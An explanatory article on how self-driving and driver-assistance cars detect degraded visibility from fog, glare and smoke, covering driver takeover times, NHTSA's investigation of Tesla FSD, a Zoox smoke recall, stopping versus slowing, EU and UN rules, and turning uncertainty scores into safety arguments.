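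To choose a lower speed in fog, a car needs an estimate of how far ahead it can detect obstacles, not just an alarm. A car travelling at speed v that starts braking after t seconds, with a deceleration of a, covers v · t + v²/(2a) before it stops. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car that can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead can safely drive at up to 24 metres a second (86 km/h). If fog cuts that range to 30 metres, the safe speed falls to about 16 metres a second (58 km/h). Few monitors in the research literature estimate this range.

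### How long drivers need

Takeover time is the time from the car's request, or from the dangerous event itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that their mean was 2.72 seconds and their range was 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when holding a device or doing another visual task.

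Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time available, so the 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used driving simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially.

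Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that individual times could be much longer than the means they analysed, and that they measured how fast drivers took over but not how well. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few drivers take much longer than the rest, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and an invented standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 16% of drivers would then need more than 4 seconds, and 1% would need more than 7.9. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel 82 metres before the average driver took over, and at least 237 metres for the slowest 1%. Braking to a stop would take another 75 metres.

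Some cars on sale give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations where their steering assistance reached its limits. One car warned the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who responded in 0.69 seconds, the fastest average in the meta-analysis, would have been too late in both cars.

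A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when that time is unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its particular driver will take to respond and add a buffer. A monitor for fog or glare can support this only if it detects the problem well before the car meets an obstacle.

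### Tesla's degradation detection system

The US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras could no longer see well enough.

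The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crash reports. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, and by then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

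Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA says its concerns cover both the original and updated systems. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

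NHTSA selected these nine cases because a crash had occurred, so they show that the system can fail but not how often it does. They leave out occasions when an alert came in time and the driver took over. There may also have been more crashes, since Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026 the regulator asked Tesla for the missing measurements. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the time between each of these events:

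- An obstruction, such as a bank of fog, comes into view and the system recognises it.
- The system recognises the obstruction and decides whether to stay engaged.
- The system detects the obstruction and alerts the driver.
- The system alerts the driver and disengages.

A delay at any of these stages leaves the driver less time to respond. Suppose a car is six seconds from a stopped truck when low sun hits its cameras (the times are invented). If the system takes three seconds to recognise the glare and another half second to issue an alert, the driver has 2.5 seconds left, which is less than the average takeover time and leaves no time to brake. An attentive driver may notice the glare without an alert, but NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

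NHTSA also asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, information a car needs to choose a safe speed. It has requested the studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers would react more slowly to a silent alert, though Tesla might reply that frequent chimes teach drivers to ignore them. NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real problems.

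NHTSA asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to prepare for a takeover when fog appears.

These documents don't establish whether the system uses the driving network's own uncertainty. NHTSA asks about confidence thresholds, and about the training data and error counts of two components called the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that Tesla trained at least part of the system to recognise poor visibility, but it could have done so with or without an uncertainty estimate. The documents also don't attribute the crashes to covariate shift. Tesla's training data may contain plenty of glare, in which case the images from the crashes resembled the training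 data but lacked the information FSD needed.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described another change, a "direct photon-counting" capability that, by NHTSA's account, is supposed to eliminate the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the software and hardware versions that have it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Even if the capability works against glare, it can't recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

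Tesla's answers about the time intervals and the detection algorithm were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight other questions, including those about photon counting and alert thresholds. The answers do not appear to be public, and by early December there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the investigation or that Tesla had issued a recall over it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, in this case by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

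### When nobody on board can take over

A robotaxi can't rely on its passengers to take over the driving. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The software therefore has to recognise the problem and reach a safe state without help from anyone in the car, though perhaps with help from a remote operator.

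A recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows what can happen when recognition comes late. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes an empty Zoox vehicle that came upon heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and first responders closed two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was injured, and Zoox found no similar event in its records.

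Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company first strengthened its existing measures to keep cars away from active fires, then released a software update on 15 July to improve smoke detection. Keeping cars away from known fires doesn't require the cars to recognise anything, but it fails if the operator doesn't yet know about a fire. The filing gives no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the perception network misread the smoke or the planner responded badly to it. The vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the extra sensors did not remove the need to recognise bad conditions.

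The remote operator helped only after the vehicle had stopped, which is probably the more realistic way to use a remote operator. An operator who has been watching another car needs time to understand the scene, and the video may show the same smoke that made the software unreliable. Fog or smoke can also affect many cars at once. Suppose a fleet of 500 cars has ten operators, each call takes two minutes, and each car normally calls once every ten hours. The operators then receive 50 calls an hour, or about 10 minutes of work each. If fog causes all 500 cars to call at the same time, the last one waits more than an hour and a half.

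The fire scene was part of a wider problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle-safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. A car can block a fire engine even when it stops in a way that meets its own safety criteria.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

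When a car can't continue driving, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". An emergency stop doesn't always achieve this, though many papers treat it as if it did. A stationary car on a fast road can be a serious hazard, especially in the conditions most likely to trigger a warning.

Suppose fog limits a following driver's view to 60 metres. The driver is travelling at 30 metres a second, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 45 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits a stationary car at about 27 metres a second (97 km/h). If the car ahead had slowed to 15 metres a second instead of stopping, the gap would have closed by 22.5 metres during the reaction and another 19 during the braking, and the cars would not have collided. Slowing down is therefore often safer than stopping in a lane, provided the car can still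 drive safely at the lower speed.

Stopping in a live motorway lane can be fatal. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two Tesla Model 3s came to a complete stop in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, with a driver-assistance system verified as engaged. Trucks struck both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted its account of each crash, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether the software stopped the car or whether a monitor had raised an alarm.

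Sudden braking can cause a crash. NHTSA began investigating Zoox in May 2024 after two motorcyclists were injured when they ran into Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly, according to Claims Journal (2025). Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to update their software, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2025.

Pulling over avoids many of these dangers but demands more of the perception system. The car has to find a gap in the next lane, check for cyclists and recognise a hard shoulder, all using the network whose output has just become doubtful. An alarm that goes off while the fog is still thin leaves time for these steps. If the alarm comes late, the car may have to choose between stopping in its lane and changing lanes with a poor view of the traffic around it.

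### What the rules require

Regulators in Europe already require automated cars to recognise the edge of their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they are meant to work. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The system has to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, and the manufacturer needs a strategy for detecting weather that shortens the sensors' range. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk. That is longer than most takeover times in the meta-analysis, but the rule only helps if the system still drives safely until then.

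EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the system in a driverless car to detect when conditions no longer match its operational design domain, and to anticipate leaving that domain where possible. These conditions include rain, snow, fog and light. The car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the domain's boundary.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems such as FSD in countries that apply it. It deals with detecting the system's limits and informing the driver, who remains responsible throughout. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator approved FSD under this regulation in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore can't check what evidence the regulator accepted on glare or fog. In the United States, TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to complete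 broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before the current presidential term ends.

International standards describe how engineers should build the safety argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a camera network missing a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. One way to reduce the risk is to restrict the ODD, so recognising when the car reaches the ODD's boundary becomes part of the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components, including their training data and their monitoring after release. Neither document requires an ensemble, a novelty score or a minimum AUROC.

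An ODD boundary also differs from the edge of the training data. A car can check a rule such as "no driving when visibility is below 100 metres" with a visibility sensor, and the rule applies even if the network's predictions are still accurate in thicker fog. An overturned lorry on a sunny motorway may be unlike anything in the training data, though the road, weather and speed are all within the ODD. A car that detects every exit from its ODD can therefore still need a monitor for its network.

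### From an uncertainty score to a safety argument

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that safety is a property of the whole car, so no technique by itself can make a neural network safe. They draw on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software. They argue that most of the work is missing when a paper calls uncertainty estimation essential for safety-critical systems and then reports an AUROC, as papers on uncertainty often do.

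One proposal is to use an uncertainty score as a diagnostic, like a circuit that checks whether a memory chip has failed. Engineers first list the faults that matter. "Missed object" is too broad, because missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may need separate entries, as may heading errors of 5 and 10 degrees. They then set a threshold, since a fault is either present or absent, and measure the diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the score detects. Finally, they design a reaction and check whether the remaining risk is low enough.

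Separate entries can reveal a weakness that a single average would hide. RiskMonitor-G, the collision predictor of Xiong and colleagues, flagged most of UniAD's collisions with objects the planner had detected but few of those with objects it had missed. This weakness matters most in fog.

Coverage still isn't enough, because the reaction can fail and false alarms can cause crashes of their own. A simple model of the crash rate with a monitor is

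R = R₀ · (1 − c · r) + F · k,

where R₀ is the rate of crashes from network errors without the monitor, c is the coverage, r is the share of detected errors for which the reaction prevents the crash, F is the rate of false alarms and k is the chance that one of them causes a crash.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose R₀ is 1 crash per 100,000 hours, c is 0.9 and r is 0.8, so 0.28 of those crashes remain with the monitor. If the car responds to every alarm by stopping in its lane, and one false stop in 20,000 causes a crash, a false alarm every ten hours adds 0.5 crashes per 100,000 hours. The total is 0.78, a modest improvement. With a false alarm every hour, the total is 5.28, more than five times the rate without a monitor. A gentle reduction in speed might prevent only 40% of the crashes it responds to, but if one false slowdown in ten million causes a crash, the total is 0.65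 even with a false alarm every hour. With the same score and threshold, the car's reaction can therefore determine whether the monitor reduces or increases crashes.

Aravantinos and Schlicht doubt that anyone can validate an uncertainty estimate directly, because there is no true uncertainty to compare it with. They consider it more promising to test how often the score crosses its threshold when a fault is present, which would give engineers the coverage c. NHTSA wants similar data from Tesla: the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test examples showing fog, glare and dust.

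Covariate shift limits what such a test can prove. A coverage of 90% measured in artificial fog may not hold in real smoke, and importance weighting can't correct the figure if the test set contains no smoke. An engineer can restrict the operational design domain to conditions in which the coverage is known, but the car then needs a reliable way to detect when it has left them.
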